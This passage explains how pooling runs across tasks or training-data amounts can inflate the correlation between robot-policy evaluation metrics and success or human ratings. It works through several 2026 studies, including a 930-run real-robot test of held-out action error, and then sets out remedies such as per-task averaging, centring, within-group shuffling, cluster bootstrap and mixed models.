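Runs of the same task are less alike than four videos of one run, but the error is of the same kind. If the metric and the ratings are unrelated and every group has m runs, the variance of their correlation grows by a factor of roughly

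$$1 + (m-1)\,I_x I_y,$$

where $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the correlations between two runs from the same group, on the metric and on the ratings. With seven tasks of 15 runs each and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 4.5. The 105 runs then carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, and a test at the 5% level would find a significant correlation about a third of the time when none exists.

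### A study of 930 runs on a real robot

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows how much grouping can change a result. The standard is success on the robot, not a human rating of quality. The items are checkpoints (saved versions of a trained policy), so this is a system-level check.

A low-cost robot arm had to pick out a green ball from two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations by steering the arm, set 25 aside, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. The policies came from four families, ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. Diffusion Policy was trained separately on the original demonstrations and on a version without the idle seconds before the demonstrator first moved, which makes five model lines.

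The metric, held-out action error, uses the 25 demonstrations that no policy had trained on. At each scored frame, the policy predicts the next stretch of movement, and the error is the average absolute difference between its commands and the demonstrator's. Cowling compared this error with the success rates of 82 checkpoints over 930 runs, usually ten per checkpoint. Lower error should mean more success, so a useful metric would correlate negatively with success rate.

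Within every model line, checkpoints with lower error succeeded more often. But training on more demonstrations both lowers error and raises success. ACT, for example, went from 1 success in 40 runs with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. To see how strong a correlation the number of demonstrations could produce by itself, Cowling ran 5,000 simulations in which every checkpoint had the average success rate for its line and amount of data, so the error contained no further information about success.

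A second analysis removed the effect of data quantity directly. Cowling subtracted the average error and average success rate for each amount of data, then recomputed ρ on what remained. The p-value came from 10,000 shuffles of the results within groups of checkpoints trained on the same amount of data.

The table covers 75 of the checkpoints. Its last column was recomputed using the Bonett-Wright formula, with the sample size reduced by four because the analysis subtracts five averages instead of one.

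| Model line | Checkpoints | ρ, error and success | Expected from amount of data alone (95% range) | ρ with equal data (p) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | 0.28 (0.82) | −0.26 to 0.69 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 (0.69) | −0.55 to 0.43 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 (0.85) | −0.73 to 0.44 |
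| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | 0.11 (0.75) | −0.77 to 0.85 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to 0.29) | −0.16 (1.00) | −0.86 to 0.75 |

All five correlations are about as strong as differences in the amount of training data alone would produce. Someone who already knows how many demonstrations a policy was trained on would learn little more about its success from its error. If Cowling had looked only at the correlations, ACT's −0.88 would have seemed like excellent validation.

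Cowling concludes that the correlation vanishes among checkpoints with equal data. The evidence is weaker than "vanishes" suggests. For ACT, the interval makes a useful correlation stronger than about −0.3 unlikely, but for SmolVLA the true correlation could be −0.5. The two Diffusion Policy lines have only two checkpoints for each amount of data. That allows 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.0625 however good the metric was.

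If the true correlation is the same in all five lines, combining them gives an estimate of about 0.02, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.3 (recomputed). Strong agreement is therefore unlikely, but weak agreement is still possible.

The success rates were also noisy. With ten runs per checkpoint, each rate has an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points. The differences between ACT checkpoints with equal data could be due to chance (p = 0.11), so even a perfect metric would have had little to predict. The success rates of SmolVLA's checkpoints differed by more than expected from chance (p = 0.04), but their errors differed by only about 1%.

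The p-value of 0.82 for ACT is also puzzling, because a two-sided test of a correlation of 0.28 over 20 items gives about 0.23. Cowling doesn't state whether the test was one- or two-sided. Neither p-value is significant, so the conclusion is the same with either.

### The reversed ranking of the five lines

At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate across the five model lines was +0.90, so lines with lower error tended to succeed less often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 runs across all amounts of data. The exact p-value is 0.083 with only five lines, and two of them are versions of the same policy.

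Part of the reversal comes from how the study measures error. ACT's error covers the next 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's only 24, and predictions get worse further ahead. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both use 50 steps. The less successful policy had the lower error, but a single pair would be in the wrong order half the time by chance. It matters more that their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

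The difference came from runs in which the arm never left its rest position. These made up 47% of SmolVLA's runs and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's, but none of ACT's or π0.5's. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the problem, because the demonstrator always moved. When the arm moved, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often at 200 demonstrations (71% and 73%).

Cowling therefore analyzed SmolVLA's starts and successes separately. Error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the runs that started. This suggests that the metric measures skill at the task but doesn't capture failures to start. However, the −0.81 covers checkpoints with different amounts of data, so it may partly reflect the amount of data. Some of the success rates also come from very few runs. At 200 demonstrations, the arm started in only two of ten runs for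 one checkpoint and three of ten for another.

Trimming the demonstrations had a large effect that the error did not reflect. In matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 runs to 34 in 70, while its error looked slightly worse, though the two errors come from different frames and aren't strictly comparable. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to find broken training runs, but not to choose between finished checkpoints or policy families. The study covers one task on one robot, tested in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the failures to start may be less common elsewhere.

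The same paper has another example of pooling. Cowling measured how far each of the ten test positions of the ball was from the nearest position in the training data. Over all 50 combinations of position and amount of data, distance correlated with success at −0.65. With the amount of data held fixed, the average correlation was −0.26 (p = 0.08). More demonstrations both shortened the distances and improved the policies.

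### Sixteen pairs from four tasks

In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had little choice but to pool their data. Their benchmark tests methods that train robots partly on videos of people. To find out whether success in simulation predicts success on a real robot, they tested four methods on four tasks: putting a mug on a plate, stacking bowls, fitting a ring onto a peg, and putting three toys in a box.

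Each task has only four methods, so even perfect agreement on one task can't be statistically significant. Because such small samples make rank correlations unstable, Xiao and colleagues pooled all 16 method-task pairs. The pooled ρ was 0.851 for policies trained with the full set of human videos and 0.940 for policies trained on robot demonstrations alone.

Much of this agreement may come from differences in task difficulty. With the human videos, the average simulated success rate was 65% for the mug and 56% for the bowls, but 13% for each of the other two tasks (recomputed). If the eight pairs from the easier tasks all ranked above the other eight, both in simulation and in reality, ρ would be 0.75 even if the rankings within each half were uncorrelated. The observed 0.851 isn't far above that. Most people can guess that fitting a ring onto a peg is harder than putting a mug on a plate,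 so a simulator has to do more than rank tasks by difficulty to be useful for comparing methods.

The paper also reports the mean maximum rank violation for each task, which removes the differences between tasks. With the human videos, it was 0 for the mug, 0.171 for the bowls, 0.037 for the ring and 0.033 for the toys. The simulator therefore ranked the methods perfectly on the mug task and made sizeable errors on the bowls. The low values for the ring and the toys may not reflect accurate ranking, because if most methods nearly always fail on the real robot, as they did in simulation, their success rates are too close together for a large violation.

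### What pooling did to seven tasks

The metric proposed by Genua and colleagues had a pooled ρ of 0.81 over all 105 runs, but its ρ on single tasks ranged from 0.37 (closing a drawer) to 0.93 (plugging in a charger). With 15 runs per task, those two values have intervals of −0.19 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.98. A rough test for any difference among the seven tasks gives a p-value of about 0.1, so sampling error could account for much of the range (all recomputed, ignoring ties). Still, 0.81 is a poor prediction of the metric's ρ on drawers alone.

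The next table compares pooled correlations with the plain average of the seven per-task values. The averages are recomputations.

| Metric | Runs | ρ pooled | Average ρ over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed metric | All | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Vision-language judge | All | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Proposed metric | Successes | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Path length | Successes | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Jerk | Successes | 0.33 | 0.30 |
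| PRM-as-a-Judge | Successes | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Pooling made little difference to the proposed metric, but it doubled the apparent agreement of path length, presumably because tasks with longer paths also had lower ratings. Path length agrees with the ratings better than jerk does in the pooled figures, but worse within tasks. It is also significant only when the tasks are pooled. The pooled 0.42 has a p-value of about 0.0001 if the 81 runs are treated as independent, while the within-task average of 0.20 has one of about 0.09 (both recomputed). For the vision-language judge, pooling made the agreement look slightly weaker.

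### Removing the differences between groups

The simplest remedy is to average the per-task correlations, as Navasardyan and colleagues and Xue and colleagues did. According to Deutsch and colleagues, translation researchers call this "group-by-item" and pooling "no-grouping". Averaging works even if the metric's scale differs between tasks, and it counts every task equally, however many runs it has.

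An average also varies much less than the individual correlations. With four items and no true relation, a single ρ has a standard deviation of 0.58. The average of four independent ones has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a value above about 0.57 would be significant. Xiao and colleagues could have reported such an average instead of pooling. But the same four methods appear in every task, and a method that does well on one task often does well on another, so the four correlations aren't independent.

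A second approach, centring, subtracts each task's average score from its scores and each task's average rating from its ratings, then computes one correlation over all the runs. Bakdash and Marusich describe a version for Pearson's correlation that fits parallel straight lines, one for each group. Seven tasks of 15 runs leave 97 degrees of freedom, only six fewer than a pooled correlation, so centring loses little power. The method assumes that the relation is linear and that errors are about equally large in every group. If the slopes differ widely, the result can be near zero even though the metric works well on some tasks.

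Centring may not fully remove group differences from Spearman's ρ. Two groups with the same average can have different average *ranks* if their values are skewed differently, so ranking the centred values can bring back some of the difference between groups. This may be one reason for Cowling's odd p-values.

Ranking the runs within each task and then correlating those ranks avoids the problem. It also allows a task scored in metres to be combined with one scored in degrees. Very small groups give coarse ranks, since with two runs the only possible ranks are 1 and 2. Tu and colleagues therefore estimate the ranks with a model that also uses data from other groups. In their simulations, the within-group estimate was reliable except when there were only two groups of two or five items each. Confidence intervals for the pooled coefficient were accurate only with at least 10 groups, and those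 for the between-group coefficient only with at least 25. However, the simulations used the same within-group correlation in every group. If the correlation varies between tasks, a handful of tasks isn't enough to predict it for a new one.

Before using any of these methods, a lab can test a dummy metric. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of translation metrics, includes "sentinel" metrics that use only the source text. They give every translation of a sentence the same score, so any pooled agreement with human ratings must come from differences between sentences. The robot version would give every run the average rating for its task. In the first two-task example above, this dummy has a pooled ρ of 0.87, higher than the metric's 0.76. For Cowling's checkpoints, the number of demonstrations serves as the dummy.

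### Shuffling within groups and resampling whole tasks

A permutation test can also account for the groups if it shuffles ratings only among runs of the same task. In the first two-task example, the pooled ρ across these shuffles ranges from 0.52 to 1 and averages 0.76, which equals the observed value. The test therefore finds no evidence that the metric can distinguish between runs of the same task.

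This test assumes that runs within a group are exchangeable, but runs of the same task aren't always. In the drawer task of Genua and colleagues, for example, jerk depended strongly on the policy. Shuffling only among runs that share both a task and a policy would account for this, but a policy had at most five runs per task, which leaves few arrangements. In H2RBench, the safest test would relabel the four methods in the same way on every task. That gives only 24 relabellings, so the p-value can't go below 1/24, or about 0.042.

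A lab can compute a confidence interval for ρ with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks with replacement, instead of single runs, and recomputes ρ each time. The middle 95% of these ρ values forms the interval. This interval shows how much ρ might change with a different set of tasks, provided the lab's tasks resemble a random sample of the ones it cares about.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses this method. It compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions, the formulas that a policy learns to maximise. Two of its authors rated 257 clips from 22 simulated tasks for how fully the task was completed, and compared the ratings with each benchmark's own score.

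| Benchmark | Clips | Tasks | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | 257 | 22 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

Treating the 257 clips as independent would have given an interval of about 0.49 to 0.66 (recomputed), less than half as wide as the published one. HumanoidBench has only two tasks, so resampling tasks with replacement can produce only three combinations, far too few for an interval. The team resampled individual clips instead and warns that the result is optimistic. It is narrower than the Assistax interval, even though Assistax has slightly more clips and five tasks. Five tasks are also few, with 126 possible combinations, and intervals from so few groups are often too narrow.

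Resampling whole tasks corrects the interval but leaves ρ unchanged, so ρ can still reflect a correlation that exists only between tasks. To measure agreement within tasks, a lab has to resample whole tasks and compute a within-task correlation on each resample.

Mixed models handle both problems at once. For run $i$ of task $j$, a simple one is

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha + a_j + (\beta + b_j)\,\text{metric}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

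Here $a_j$ allows raters to be more generous on some tasks, $\beta$ is the average relation between metric and rating, and $b_j$ lets that relation differ by task. The metric should be centred within each task first, or $\beta$ will mix the two kinds of agreement again. The model treats the task effects as draws from a common, usually normal, distribution and pulls the estimates for tasks with few samples toward the average. A lab can add similar terms for policies and raters, which is hard to do with the other methods.

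The model has to estimate how much the groups vary, which it can't do well from only a few groups. Bakdash and Marusich give five as the usual minimum, and letting slopes differ by task takes even more data. Genua and colleagues have seven tasks, just enough to let intercepts vary by task, but their three policies are too few to do the same by policy. A lab with such data would have to give each policy its own fixed intercept and limit its conclusions to those three policies.
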